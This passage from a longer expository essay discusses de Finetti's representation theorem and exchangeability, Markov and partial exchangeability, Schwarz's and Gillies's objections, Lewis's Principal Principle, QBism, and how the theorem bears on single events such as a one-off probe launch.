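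If the question is about all N events, the error need not be small, however long the series is. Vovk compares exchangeability with the assumption that trials are independent and all have the same probabilities. If someone shuffles cards numbered 1 to 7 and deals them all, the numbers are exchangeable and certain to be different. If the seven numbers were instead drawn independently with the same probabilities, the probability that they would all be different would be at most 7!/7⁷, or about 0.6 per cent. With 18 cards, it would be below one in three million, roughly the standard particle physicists use to announce a discovery.

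With yes-or-no events the difference is smaller, but it remains. A person can have exchangeable credences about a thousand tosses and be certain of exactly 500 heads. If the tosses are independent with a fixed chance, the probability of exactly 500 heads is at most 2.52 per cent, and averaging over different chances can't raise that maximum. For half a million heads in a million tosses, the maximum is about 0.08 per cent.

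Vovk shows that, for unending series, any test that rejects one of the two assumptions also rejects the other. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability its standard axioms, thought discussions of how to apply it should leave out unending series. According to Vovk, he even objected to publishing a paper on infinite random sequences by his student and close collaborators in a journal he edited. Vovk replies that the theorem also covers observations that arrive one at a time with no fixed end, much as in Schwarz's version of the proof.

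Vovk also remarks that exchangeability is easy to achieve in a finite dataset, because anyone can shuffle it. Suppose a meteorologist writes the weather on each of the last thousand days on a card and shuffles the cards. Draws from the pack are exchangeable for her even if the climate changed halfway through. But tomorrow's weather is not in the pack, so shuffling gives her no reason to treat tomorrow like the recorded days. To predict tomorrow's weather from the record, she has to judge that tomorrow belongs to the same series.

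### Coins of two shapes

People often regard some events as interchangeable with each other but not with others. De Finetti discussed such cases in a paper he presented at a colloquium in Geneva in 1937 and published the next year. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin and a lopsided coin in some mixed order. An observer may think that the order of the bent coin's tosses is irrelevant, and likewise for the lopsided coin, but not be willing to swap a toss of one for a toss of the other. The tosses are partially exchangeable for her if her credence in a sequence depends only on the number of successes and failures for each coin.

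If she could continue both sets of tosses without end, the theorem gives each coin its own as-if chance. Suppose the bent coin lands heads h times and tails t times, and the lopsided coin lands heads j times and tails u times. Then

Cr(the sequence) = ∫∫ θ₁ʰ(1 − θ₁)ᵗ θ₂ʲ(1 − θ₂)ᵘ dμ(θ₁, θ₂).

The mixing distribution now gives weights to pairs of values. These weights determine how much she learns about one coin from the other. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains that de Finetti saw this as a kind of reasoning by analogy between similar but distinguishable coins.

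For example, suppose she thinks each coin's θ is either 0.8 or 0.2. If she considers the coins similar, she might give a weight of 0.4 to both being 0.8, 0.4 to both being 0.2, and 0.1 to each of the mixed pairs. The table compares her credence in heads on the first toss of the lopsided coin with the credences of someone who is certain that both coins have the same θ and someone who gives all four pairs a weight of 0.25.

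| How she regards the coins | Before any toss | After one head with the bent coin | After a hundred heads with the bent coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly alike | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Similar | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If she considers the coins similar, no record of the bent coin, however long, can raise her credence in heads on the lopsided coin above 0.68. The lopsided coin's own record also soon outweighs the bent coin's. After a hundred heads with the bent coin, three tails with the lopsided coin would lower that credence to 0.24. Huttegger argues more generally that the influence of this kind of analogy does not last very long.

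A person who regards the coins as exactly alike treats all the tosses as one exchangeable series. De Finetti also considered people who regard the coins as nearly alike, and *Approximate exchangeability and de Finetti priors in 2022* (Diaconis, 2023) reviews his approach. Such a person's μ would put most of its weight on pairs in which θ₁ and θ₂ are nearly equal.

At the opposite extreme, every event is its own kind, as if each coin had a different shape and could be tossed only once. Each kind then contains only one event, so there is nothing to rearrange, and any coherent credences are partially exchangeable. Each event has its own θ, and unless the person's μ already links these θs, even a thousand outcomes will not change her credence in the next.

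Between these extremes, people have to choose how finely to sort events. Huttegger mentions medical trials, where a doctor may be willing to treat patients as exchangeable among men and among women but not across the two groups. She could also sort by age, smoking and so on. But ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of patient, so a trial with a thousand patients would average fewer than one per kind. The finer the sorting, the more she has to rely on her opinions about how the kinds resemble each other. The theorem takes the kinds as given, so it doesn't help her decide where to stop.

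### Wet days and dry days

The order of events may also matter because each one affects the next. Most people think rain is more likely after a wet day than after a dry one, so they do not judge daily weather to be exchangeable. They may still think the order matters only through how often each kind of day follows a wet day and how often each follows a dry one.

Credences are Markov exchangeable if they are always equal for sequences that start with the same outcome and have the same number of each kind of transition. Zaman (1984), in *Urn Models for Markov Exchangeability*, credits the idea to de Finetti. If D is a dry day and W a wet one, DDWWD and DWWDD both start dry and contain one transition each from dry to dry, dry to wet, wet to wet and wet to dry. A person with Markov exchangeable credences must therefore have the same credence in both. She can have a lower credence in DWDWD, which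 has just as many wet days but changes between dry and wet four times.

The corresponding theorem uses Markov chains, which here have two as-if chances of rain, one for days after a wet day and one for days after a dry day. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved that for recurrent processes, meaning those that keep returning to the state they started in, Markov exchangeable credences are exactly the averages of Markov chains. In *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, Zaman (1986) proved an approximate version for finite series. Markov exchangeable credences about a stretch of a longer series are nearly an average of Markov chains, provided that the credences are also the same whichever day the series starts on.

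The theorem needs the process to be recurrent. Suppose a machine works every day until it breaks, and never works again. Different histories of the same length always have different transitions, because the transitions determine the day it breaks. So any credences about that day are Markov exchangeable, including certainty that the machine will break on day five. No average of Markov chains gives that certainty, since a chain with a fixed daily chance of breakdown always leaves some probability for another day, or for no breakdown. This makes it hard to apply the theorem to events that can happen only once.

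### Heads, tails, heads, tails

In the 2025 blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz argues that a rational person's credences should not be exchangeable even for coin tosses. Suppose the first twenty tosses come out HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Most people would expect heads next, because the coin seems to be alternating. After THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, they would have no idea what comes next. Both sequences have ten heads and ten tails, so a person with exchangeable credences must have the same credence in heads after either. For Mr B, whose μ is uniform, that credence is 11/22, or 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 after a million alternating tosses.

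A defender of de Finetti might switch to Markov exchangeability, which works for this sequence but not for some longer patterns. Here heads has followed tails nine times out of nine, so with uniform weights the rule of succession gives a probability of 10/11 that the next toss is heads. Now suppose the sequence repeats HHT, and the last two of twenty tosses were both heads. Most people would expect tails next. But tails has followed heads only 6 times out of 13, so the Markov version gives it a probability of 7/15, slightly less than a half. A rule that looked back two tosses would handle this pattern but fail on a longer one. Schwarz thinks that a rational credence is a mixture of all these possibilities, and that such a mixture has no useful symmetry.

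He then suggests a repair that starts with a finite list of patterns, such as HTHT… and HHTHHT…, each continuing forever. The person divides her credence between these patterns and the hypothesis that the sequence is none of them. Her credences conditional on that hypothesis can still be an average of independent trials. Ruling out the patterns removes only a few of the infinitely many possible sequences, and Mr B, for example, already has credence zero in each of those. Schwarz thinks she can also add Markov chains to the mixture.

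A small initial credence in a pattern is enough to produce the right behaviour. Suppose Mr B gives HTHT… a weight of one in a million and keeps his uniform μ for the rest. If the pattern holds, the twenty alternating tosses are certain, while the uniform μ gives that sequence a credence of 10! 10!/21!, or about one in 3.9 million. After seeing it, Mr B has credence 0.80 in the pattern and 0.90 in heads on the next toss. If the irregular sequence comes up instead, the first toss refutes the pattern, and his credence in heads on the next toss ends up at 0.5, as before.

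Schwarz worries about the hard boundary between patterned and random sequences, and about the requirement that D be finite, though he suspects he could drop that requirement. A more serious problem for a subjectivist is that as-if chance no longer comes from one simple judgement. De Finetti's original test only required a person to ask whether she would bet on HHT and THH at the same price. Now she also has to decide which patterns to take seriously and how much weight to give them. The theorem doesn't settle either question, and it represents only the credence that remains after she has decided both.

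As Huttegger explains, de Finetti did not think that rationality requires exchangeability. He considered it a personal judgement that presupposes some knowledge of the situation, which is nearly the opposite of the view that ignorance implies exchangeability. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone who suspects that the coin alternates, because she doesn't consider the tosses exchangeable. This reply is consistent, but it also excludes anyone who would start to suspect a trick after enough alternating tosses, which is probably everyone. Their credences are at best approximately exchangeable.

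In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz considers Ray Solomonoff's universal prior as a candidate for an ideal reasoner's credences. This prior favours sequences that short computer programs can generate. It has very few symmetries, but no computer can calculate it. Schwarz therefore looks for the source of exchangeability in the limits of real minds. Fifty tosses can come out in about 1.1 quadrillion ways, far too many for anyone to store a credence for each. He conjectures that the brain uses something like a Beta distribution over θ, which needs only two numbers, both easy to update.

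If Schwarz is right, people's credences about coins are roughly exchangeable because their brains already represent the coin as having an unknown chance. De Finetti instead started with the judgement that order doesn't matter and used it to explain talk of chance. Schwarz can still say that the chance exists only in the brain's model of the coin, but he no longer needs the theorem to explain why the model includes it.

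## Does the theorem make objective chance unnecessary?

Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms think the theorem makes objective chance unnecessary. In *Ten Great Ideas about Chance* (2017), they wrote that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost", because the mathematics of learning from experience stays the same. Schwarz, who quotes the line, thinks there is also something to gain, because the theorem explains why people can learn about chances from outcomes, while believers in objective chance have to assume that they can.

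### Learning about a hidden dial

Schwarz asks what God would have to do to create a world in which coin tosses are truly a matter of chance. God turns a dial to set the chance of heads, say to 0.8, and also chooses how each toss lands. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, its setting doesn't restrict how the tosses land, since a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads can still land tails a hundred times in a row. It is then unclear how people who see only the tosses could learn anything about the dial.

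To conclude from a hundred tails that the dial is probably not at 0.8, a person needs a rule that connects chances with credences. With the dial at 0.8, the chance of that run is 0.2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁷⁰, but this number is itself a chance, so it is only a further fact about the dial. Believers in chance have a rule that makes the connection, and hardly anyone doubts it, but Schwarz thinks they can't explain why it holds if the dial and the outcomes are separate parts of reality.

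Defining chance as frequency does not help. Suppose "the chance of heads is 0.6" means that six of a coin's ten tosses land heads. Then once six heads have come up, the remaining tosses must all be tails. The tosses are therefore not independent given the chance, but the usual form of Bayes' rule requires them to be.

De Finetti's account avoids the problem because θ is not a separate part of reality. If the statistician gives equal weight to 0.8 and 0.2, we can follow Schwarz and define her credence in "heads, and θ is 0.8" as the part of the average that comes from 0.8, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Dividing by the weight of 0.5 gives her credence in heads if θ is 0.8, which is 0.8. Her credence follows the as-if chance by definition, so she doesn't need a further rule.

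The theorem doesn't answer a sceptic who asks why early tosses should tell us anything about later ones. A believer in chance assumes that the same chance of heads governs every toss, and a subjectivist starts with credences in which early heads count in favour of later heads. The subjectivist still has an advantage, because her assumption is only about tosses and she doesn't need a second one to connect them to an unobservable chance.

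### The Principal Principle

The rule that believers in chance rely on is called the Principal Principle. The philosopher David Lewis gave it that name in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) because he thought it captured all we know about chance. Lewis counted himself a subjectivist, but he thought science needed chance as well as credence. He argued that people can have credences about chances, such as the chance that a tritium atom will decay within a year.

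Lewis introduced the principle with a questionnaire. Suppose you are sure that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads at noon. Your credence in heads should then be 0.5. Suppose you also learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain sure about the chance. Lewis says your credence should still be 0.5, because the record matters only as evidence about the chance. Now suppose it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. Your credence should be close to 1, even if you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50 per cent. Lewis calls the earlier tosses admissible evidence and the witness's report inadmissible.

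In general, let C be any reasonable initial credence function, let X be the statement that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. The Principal Principle is then

C(A | X and E) = x.

Someone who is unsure of the chance should average its possible values, weighting each by her credence in it. De Finetti's formula gives the same answer if we read those credences as the weights in μ.

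Lewis's main reason for believing in chance is that we already have the concept. We think an atom has a certain chance of decaying whatever anyone believes, and even if there are no other atoms like it. He admits that philosophers may find this troublesome, but writes that "if we can't understand it, so much the worse for us". He also argues that frequency cannot replace chance. A coin with a 50 per cent chance of heads has some chance of producing any frequency of heads, so frequency and chance can differ.

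The fact that people have the concept of chance would hardly have moved de Finetti, since people once had the concept of phlogiston too. The questionnaire is more of a challenge, because it distinguishes two people with credence 0.5 in heads, one who knows nothing about the coin and one who is sure that it is fair. But de Finetti can also distinguish them, by how they respond to evidence. After seven heads in ten tosses, Mr B, with his uniform μ, moves from 0.5 to 0.667, whereas someone with all her weight on 0.5 doesn't move. Lewis says that certainty about a chance makes uncertainty about the outcome "resilient", and we can describe resilience by listing the evidence that would leave a credence unchanged. This works for coins, which have a record of tosses, but it is less clear how it would work for an atom with no others like it.

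### Red or Blue

Donald Gillies thinks that de Finetti's theory implicitly depends on objective chance. He argues that we can safely judge events exchangeable only if we already believe they are objectively independent. The blog post *Gillies' Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014) summarizes his conclusion that there seem to be objective probabilities in the world.

His example is a game called "Red or Blue". Popper (1996) used it in *Realism and the Aim of Science* to argue against the rule that the observed frequency is the best estimate of a probability. A gambler tosses a fair coin on credit, winning a shilling for each head and losing one for each tail. After each toss, the event is Red if he owes the bank money and Blue otherwise. Other people bet on the colours.

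The colours come in long stretches because a gambler deep in debt needs many wins to get out of it. Popper takes figures from the mathematician William Feller for a coin tossed every second for a year. One colour will more likely than not turn up for over ten months of the year in total, although neither colour is favoured at the start, except slightly because a zero balance counts as Blue.

Suppose Mr B sees only the colours, judges them exchangeable and has a uniform μ. The first hundred events are all Blue, which has a probability of about 8 per cent. By the rule of succession, his credence that the next event will be Red is 1/102, which is exactly right. Then a Red comes up. His credence in another Red is now 2/103, so he will accept about 2p for a ticket that pays £1 if the next event is Red. But the gambler must be exactly one shilling in debt, so the next event will be Red if the coin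 lands tails, and the ticket is worth 50p. The probability that the next hundred events will all be Red is about 8 per cent, but Mr B's credence in this is less than one in 10⁵⁷.

More data won't help him. He expects the proportion of Blues to move by about 0.04 between the hundredth event and the ten-thousandth, but it typically moves by more than 0.4, and it never converges.

A defender of de Finetti can point out that nobody who knew the rules would judge the colours exchangeable. On the first two tosses, Red then Blue has probability 1/4, but Blue then Red is impossible because a gambler who wins the first toss can't be in debt after losing the second. Someone who knows the rules can judge the coin tosses exchangeable and work out her credences about the colours from her credences about the tosses.

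People who don't know the rules aren't helped by believing in objective chance. If such a person assumes that the colours are independent with an unknown chance, and has Mr B's μ, she will sell the same tickets at the same prices as he does. To do better, she has to consider that each colour may depend on the one before, and Mr B can do that too. If his credences are Markov exchangeable, with uniform weights, then after the first Red his credence in another is 1/2, which is correct. According to *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), Bayesians need some form of exchangeability for the same reason that frequentists need independence. Without something in the model that repeats, neither can generalize to future observations.

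Gillies's claim also seems false as a general rule. The draws from Pólya's urn are not objectively independent, yet someone who knows how the urn works can safely judge them exchangeable. She needs to know what happens to each ball after a draw, but she can learn that without believing in objective chance.

Popper also objects that a subjectivist who learns from experience can't use the theory of games of chance, because the theory treats earlier tosses as irrelevant to later ones and she must treat them as relevant. He allows that statistics may lead us to revise our view of the conditions, for example by making us suspect that a die is loaded, but he insists that this is a different question from how probable a six is under given conditions. De Finetti's formula separates the two questions, because the record changes the weights in μ but the tosses are still independent given each θ.

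### Certain of randomness

Mr B was certain that the proportion of Blues would settle down, and he was wrong. In 1976 the philosopher Stephen Spielman argued that people who judge events exchangeable are committed to a surprising amount of this kind of certainty.

Suppose Mr B looks only at tosses that follow two heads in a row. If θ is not zero, then with probability 1 a series of independent tosses contains infinitely many of these, and the proportion of heads among them tends to θ, as it does in the whole series. Mr B's credence in this is an average of such probabilities, so it is also 1. The same argument works for any other rule that selects tosses using only the results of earlier ones, provided it never stops selecting them, and for any list of such rules. Von Mises had defined a random series as one whose long-run frequencies stay the same under selections like these. So a person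 who judges the tosses exchangeable must be certain, before seeing any of them, that the series is random in von Mises's sense.

De Finetti could resist the argument by rejecting its assumption of countable additivity, which lets a person add up her credences in infinitely many alternatives. As *The subjective theory* explains, he accepted only finite additivity, partly because nobody makes infinitely many bets. On his view, exchangeable credences imply near-certainty about long finite series, but don't settle what a person must believe about an infinite one. Gillies thinks he was wrong to reject countable additivity. In an example of Jon Williamson's, a parcel contains a print-out of some whole number, and Ms A asks Mr B to price a bet on each possible number. If only a finite amount of money can change hands, the usual betting argument then gives countable additivity too.

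A better reply is that Mr B's certainty is about how the tosses will come out, so it does not involve objective chance. Anyone who is certain that the tosses are independent with some unknown chance is just as certain that the series will be random. Both are too confident. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* makes a similar criticism, that assuming exchangeability implicitly commits people to keep assuming it whatever they observe. As with the alternating coin, the remedy is to keep some credence for other possibilities, and a believer in chance needs to do this just as much.

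### What coherence leaves open

Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, questions whether the phrase "independent events with fixed but unknown probability" is as nebulous as de Finetti said. De Finetti had written that for a subjectivist, "independent" means having no influence on her opinion, and Hintikka finds this perfectly clear. He also notes that de Finetti treated a bent coin differently from an urn with unknown contents, apparently because someone could open the urn and count the balls, while the coin has nothing to count. If so, de Finetti's difficulty was with the words "unknown probability" rather than with "independent".

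On another point Hintikka takes de Finetti's side. The philosopher Ian Hacking had denied that it makes sense to bet on a general law, because nobody could ever collect the winnings. Hintikka thinks that de Finetti's results show what such a bet means. Suppose Mr B puts half his weight on a coin with two tails and spreads the rest uniformly. His price for a £1 ticket on n tails in a row is then

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1).

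The price is 54.5p for ten tails and 50.05p for a thousand. It never falls to 50p, however long the run, and this floor is his credence that the coin will always land tails. If he had only the uniform distribution, the floor would be zero. The subjectivist can therefore explain what it is to believe in a law to some degree, using only tickets that somebody could pay out on.

Hintikka adds that it is unclear which credences count as rational learning from experience. Coherence allows some strange ones. Someone could treat a coin like an urn that starts with one heads ball and one tails ball and gains a ball of the opposite kind after every draw. After ten heads in a row, her credence in another head would be 1/12. Ms A could not make a guaranteed profit from her, and the theorem doesn't apply because her credences aren't exchangeable, so nothing in de Finetti's theory shows that she has made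 a mistake.

Henry Kyburg, who translated "Foresight" into English, was a leading critic of how much subjectivists tried to prove with betting arguments. Howson (2012), in *Modelling uncertain inference*, agrees with much of Kyburg's criticism but thinks it is less damaging to a version of subjectivism that treats probability as a kind of logic, which de Finetti and Ramsey both put forward at times. Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, compares probability with ordinary logic, which determines what follows from a set of beliefs but not which beliefs to start with. The theorem then resembles a valid argument with exchangeability as a premise. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats this as a merit of subjectivism, because it exposes the assumption behind each result that looks objective.

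Many people want more than logic from a theory of probability, but chance doesn't supply it. The Principal Principle applies only to reasonable initial credences, and Lewis declined to say what makes them reasonable. Someone could be almost sure that the coin's chance of heads falls each time it lands heads, just as the urn's would. She would obey the Principal Principle and, after ten heads, still have a credence of about 1/12 in another. Lewis and de Finetti could both call her unreasonable, but neither has a theorem that proves it.

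### Can anyone test a chance?

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold objects to a different part of de Finetti's position, the claim that statements about objective chance are meaningless. Myrvold sees no clear reason to call them meaningless, since people can test them. If a coin has a 0.5 chance of heads, the probability of 700 or more heads in a thousand tosses is less than one in 10³⁶, so anyone who sees 700 heads has an excellent reason to reject the hypothesis that the chance is 0.5. Popper similarly thought that propensities were hidden but as real as physical forces, and that we test claims about them by observing frequencies.

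De Finetti's standard was verification, and no number of tosses can verify the value of a chance. But tosses can provide evidence for one value over another. If 0.8 is correct, about 23,000 tosses will typically favour it over 0.79 by a factor of a thousand. Few scientific theories could meet a stricter standard. Elliot observes that philosophers in general now insist less on verifiable concepts, which leaves little support for de Finetti's charge that objective chance is meaningless.

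However, the possibility of a test doesn't show that chances exist. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, describes a way of falsifying probabilistic theories that he considers free of metaphysics. The method, which goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel, rejects a theory if something happens that the theory treats as practically impossible. We can test forecasts this way without asking whether they describe anything beyond the outcomes. The 700 heads would have discredited someone who priced every toss at 50p, regardless of the record, even if there were no such thing as the coin's chance. Myrvold's objection therefore shows that we can understand claims about chance, but not that any of them are true.

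### Half-lives

Schwarz imagines two scientists writing textbooks. One writes that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds, and the other that it is 42 years. Most people would say the second scientist has a fact wrong. A strict follower of de Finetti can't say so, because on that view there are only people's expectations about how fast radium atoms will decay, and the atoms themselves don't have half-lives. So Schwarz thinks it is an exaggeration to say that nothing is lost by giving up objective chance.

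The subjectivist can at least explain why physicists don't disagree like this for long. Suppose the two scientists watch ten atoms for 42 seconds and five of them decay. That result is more than 10³⁵ times as probable with the shorter half-life. The second scientist will come to accept a half-life close to 42 seconds unless his initial credence in such half-lives was practically zero. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) describes this kind of convergence as what the theorem is really about. Convergence explains why the scientists end up agreeing, but it doesn't make the second scientist wrong before they start watching.

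Radium is also a harder case than a coin. Someone who measured a coin's spin precisely enough could presumably predict how it will land better than a credence of 0.5 allows. On the usual understanding of quantum theory, no measurement on a radium atom would help predict when it will decay. Gillies thinks that a decay probability looks as objective as an isotope's mass. Ramsey could accept this, because he thought there were two concepts of probability and physics used the objective one. De Finetti could not accept it, and he didn't think that the decays had hidden causes either. Suppes's *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* discusses de Finetti's rejection of both determinism and indeterminism.

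Some physicists have extended de Finetti's view to quantum theory, an approach called QBism. Physicists calculate probabilities from an atom's quantum state, which most of them regard as a description of the atom. QBists say the state represents a person's credences about what will happen if she acts on the atom, for instance by measuring it. They then face de Finetti's problem, because laboratories routinely estimate "unknown quantum states", and it is hard to see how a person's credences could be unknown to her. Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack answered with a quantum version of the representation theorem, for which they published an elementary proof in 2002. It shows that a person who judges an unending series of quantum systems exchangeable must reason as if they all had the same unknown state.

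QBists still have to explain why physicists can't assign any half-life they like. They answer that quantum theory adds the Born rule to the requirements of coherence. This rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities, specifies how a person's credences about one measurement must fit with her credences about others. A half-life of 42 years might then be a mistake because it doesn't fit with everything else a physicist believes about the nucleus.

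The QBist position is consistent, but it relies on something that de Finetti's theorem doesn't provide. QBists agree that the Born rule is a good guide because of what the world is like, but they deny that the world contains the probabilities themselves. Someone who finds it simpler to say that radium has a half-life can accept the theorem and still say so.

### What "as if" means

De Finetti's slogan was that probability does not exist. The theorem can't establish this, because a believer in objective chance can accept every step of the proof. If she thinks that a coin has an unknown chance of heads and that the tosses are independent given that chance, her credences about the tosses are exchangeable too. She and Mr B could agree on the price of every possible ticket, so no bet on the tosses would reveal which of them believed in chance. De Finetti needs another premise to show that chance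 doesn't exist. He could add that we shouldn't believe in things we can do without, but half-lives make it doubtful that physics can do without chance.

The theorem shows that a person who judges an unending series of events exchangeable can learn from it and make predictions without believing in chance. This is the part of Diaconis and Skyrms's claim that the objections don't refute. Schwarz would rather keep talking about chance and treat it as a projection of our credences, so that we can still say that radium has a half-life that wouldn't change if we changed our minds. The theorem makes this position possible but doesn't require anyone to adopt it.

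De Finetti sometimes described his work in a similarly conciliatory way. In the 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles reproduces, he called the theorem a bridge between his approach and the old one. He also told the Second Berkeley Symposium that the subjective theory was the right basis for comparing the different points of view, and that the criticisms on all sides seemed well founded.

Writers also disagree about the words "as if". Spiegelhalter ended a 2024 essay in *Nature* by saying that probability probably doesn't exist, but that it is useful to act as if it does. Costa replies that this turns probability into a convenient fiction, whereas for de Finetti it was the logic of coherent belief, which applies whether or not it is useful. Berkovitz, however, calls de Finetti an instrumentalist.

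Costa is right about credences. If Mr B ignores the rules of probability, Ms A can take his money, whether or not he finds the rules useful. But Spiegelhalter's doubt is about objective probabilities, which de Finetti also doubted. If anything, "useful" is too weak a word for the cases the theorem covers. A person with exchangeable credences about an unending series already has the credences of someone who believes in an unknown chance, so she doesn't choose to act as if there were one. Someone who doesn't judge the events exchangeable, or has no series to put them in, may still find it useful to talk about an unknown chance, but she will need another justification.

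## What does the theorem say about a single event?

De Finetti would not have found an event that belongs to no series odd, because he thought every event happens only once.

### Every event is single

In "La prévision", de Finetti avoided the common phrase "trials of the same event". The third and fourth tosses of a coin are two separate events. A person may group them and judge them exchangeable, but she groups them to help her think, and she could have chosen a different grouping.

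De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, blamed a "terminological trick" for much of the confusion between probability and frequency. Frequency theorists use the word "event" for a vaguely defined kind of event, such as heads, and call the actual occurrences its trials. Once they have a name for the kind, they feel free to treat its members as equally probable and ignore their differences. He held that every probability is about one well-specified event. His examples include a shipwreck on the next voyage of a vessel someone wants to insure, a particular patient's prognosis, and a candidate's success in an election.

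A one-off event therefore has a probability in his sense, just as a coin toss does. The same paper gives two ways to measure it without a series of trials. In one, a person thinks of 100 cases that she considers equally probable, such as the numbers in a draw. If she thinks the event is more probable than drawing one of 16 chosen numbers, but less probable than drawing one of 17, her credence is between 16 and 17 per cent.

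The other comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who met a chemical engineer unwilling to put a number on the chance that his process would fail. Lindley asked what he would pay for a device that made the process certain to work. The engineer laughed at $10,000, took $1,000 more seriously, and after bargaining settled on $750. If a failure would have cost him, say, $50,000, his credence in failure was about 1.5 per cent.

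De Finetti did not expect much precision from such exercises. Pólya, the inventor of the urn, had written about how mathematicians assess a conjecture, which is also a single case. He thought it safer for them to say what would raise or lower their confidence, without giving numbers. De Finetti found this too pessimistic. He thought very precise estimates were silly, but a range such as 20 to 30 per cent was worth having.

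### Mr A and the packet of paper

People usually judge an event by looking at other events too. De Finetti's "La prévision" uses the death of a Mr A as one example. We can group Mr A with people of his age, in his trade, in his town, or with the same insurer. An actuary could work out a death rate for each group and would probably get four different numbers. De Finetti did not think any of the four was *the* probability of Mr A's death.

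He explained the use of such groups by comparing them to a packet of paper. To find the thickness of a sheet, it is better to measure a whole packet and divide by the number of sheets. If 500 sheets are 50 millimetres thick, each is about 0.1 millimetres thick. The sheet's thickness doesn't depend on the packet, and a different packet containing it might have worked just as well.

The same arithmetic works for credences. A contract that pays £1 for every death among 1,000 people is equivalent to 1,000 tickets that each pay £1 if a particular person dies. If a coherent person values the contract at £12, her prices for the tickets must add up to £12, so they average 1.2p. In general, the frequency she expects in a group of events equals the average of her credences in them, whether or not she considers the events exchangeable. If she has the same credence in each death, that credence is 0.012.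 Guessing the number of deaths among 1,000 people may be easier than guessing the probability that a particular person will die.

If the packet contains both card and tissue paper, the average may not fit any sheet. She then has to adjust it for whatever she knows about Mr A. De Finetti wanted people to consider the circumstances case by case, and Berkovitz quotes his advice to "enlarge one's view by comparing a given situation with others".

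The comparison with paper is imperfect because a single sheet has a thickness, and someone could measure it with a micrometer to find out which of two packets gave the better estimate. For de Finetti, Mr A's death has no probability of its own, so two people who choose different groups may reach different credences without either having made a mistake.

### Three ways to be 10 per cent sure

Suppose a space agency has built one probe and will launch it once. Three engineers, Ana, Ben and Carl, each have credence 0.1 that the launch will fail. A single event has no order to rearrange, so their credences are trivially exchangeable. De Finetti's formula becomes

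Cr(failure) = ∫₀¹ θ dμ(θ) = 0.1.

Any mixing distribution μ with an average of 0.1 fits, and there are infinitely many of these, whereas none fitted the urn with two balls.

Ana puts all her weight on θ = 0.1. She thinks launches fail because of things like lightning, which ruin one launch in ten however well the engineers do their work. Ben's μ is a Beta(1,9) distribution, because he thinks the failure rate is probably low but isn't sure how low. Carl puts a weight of 0.1 on θ = 1 and 0.9 on θ = 0. He thinks the software either contains a fatal error that would make every launch fail, or it doesn't and every launch would succeed.

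Ana, Ben and Carl all price a £1 ticket on failure at 10p. De Finetti's later method of measuring credences doesn't distinguish them either. Berkovitz explains that de Finetti wanted to do without the cunning opponent, so he adopted a variant of a scoring rule that Glenn Brier had published in 1950. In the rule's simplest form, a person names a credence and receives a penalty, which is the squared difference between her credence and 1 if the event happens, or between her credence and 0 if it doesn't. All three would receive a penalty of 0.81 if the launch failed and 0.01 if it succeeded.

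They disagree only about further launches, supposing that there are some and that all three engineers judge them exchangeable with the first.

| | Failure of the first launch | Another failure after one failure | Failure of both of two launches | At least one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, all weight on 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Ben, Beta(1,9) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
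| Carl, weight on 0 and 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After one failure in one launch, Ben's Beta(1,9) prior becomes Beta(2,9), so his credence in another failure is 2/11. An insurer who planned to cover ten launches would care a great deal which engineer to believe, but one covering a single launch would have no reason to.

Even a person's credences about two launches would not determine μ. Someone with credence 0.1 that each launch will fail can have any credence from 0.01 to 0.1 that both will fail and still have a mixing distribution. The credence that both will fail fixes the variance of μ, but many distributions have the same mean and variance. The proof that μ is unique used a person's credences about runs of every length.

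If there will never be a second launch, the engineers' credences about outcomes don't determine a unique distribution. Ana can say that the chance of failure is certainly 0.1, and Carl can say that it certainly isn't, even though they assign the same credence to every possible outcome. Each has a credence in failure, but there is no determinate as-if chance.

If we chose Ana's distribution because it is the simplest, the as-if chance of a single event would just be a person's credence in it. Nobody could be unsure of that chance or mistaken about it, and it would change whenever that person changed their mind. It would also give them nothing to learn about, which is what made talk of an unknown chance useful for the coin.

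De Finetti made a related distinction between two urns. If an urn has fixed but hidden contents, θ is the proportion of white balls, and anyone allowed to look inside could check it. Draws from Pólya's urn can have exactly the same probabilities, but de Finetti called θ "mythical" in that case. It would have to be the proportion of white balls that the urn approached as balls were added forever, and the urn would eventually hold more balls than there are atoms in the world.

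Carl's θ does best of the three by this test, because a programmer might find the error. But then θ is an ordinary fact about the software, and Carl could state all his beliefs without mentioning chance. If there is only one launch, Ben's θ can't be the failure rate over many launches, and he has not said what else anyone could inspect to find it.

### Imagining another launch

The engineers could reply that they can imagine further launches, even if nobody will carry them out. People do use imagined trials to find out what they think, and de Finetti mentions one such method that the statisticians I. J. Good and L. J. Savage often recommended for claims of extraordinary abilities. If a man says he can foresee coin tosses, a listener asks herself how many correct calls in a row would make her think it as likely as not that he can. If her answer is ten, her initial credence in his ability was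 1/1,025, because ten lucky guesses in a row have a probability of 1/1,024.

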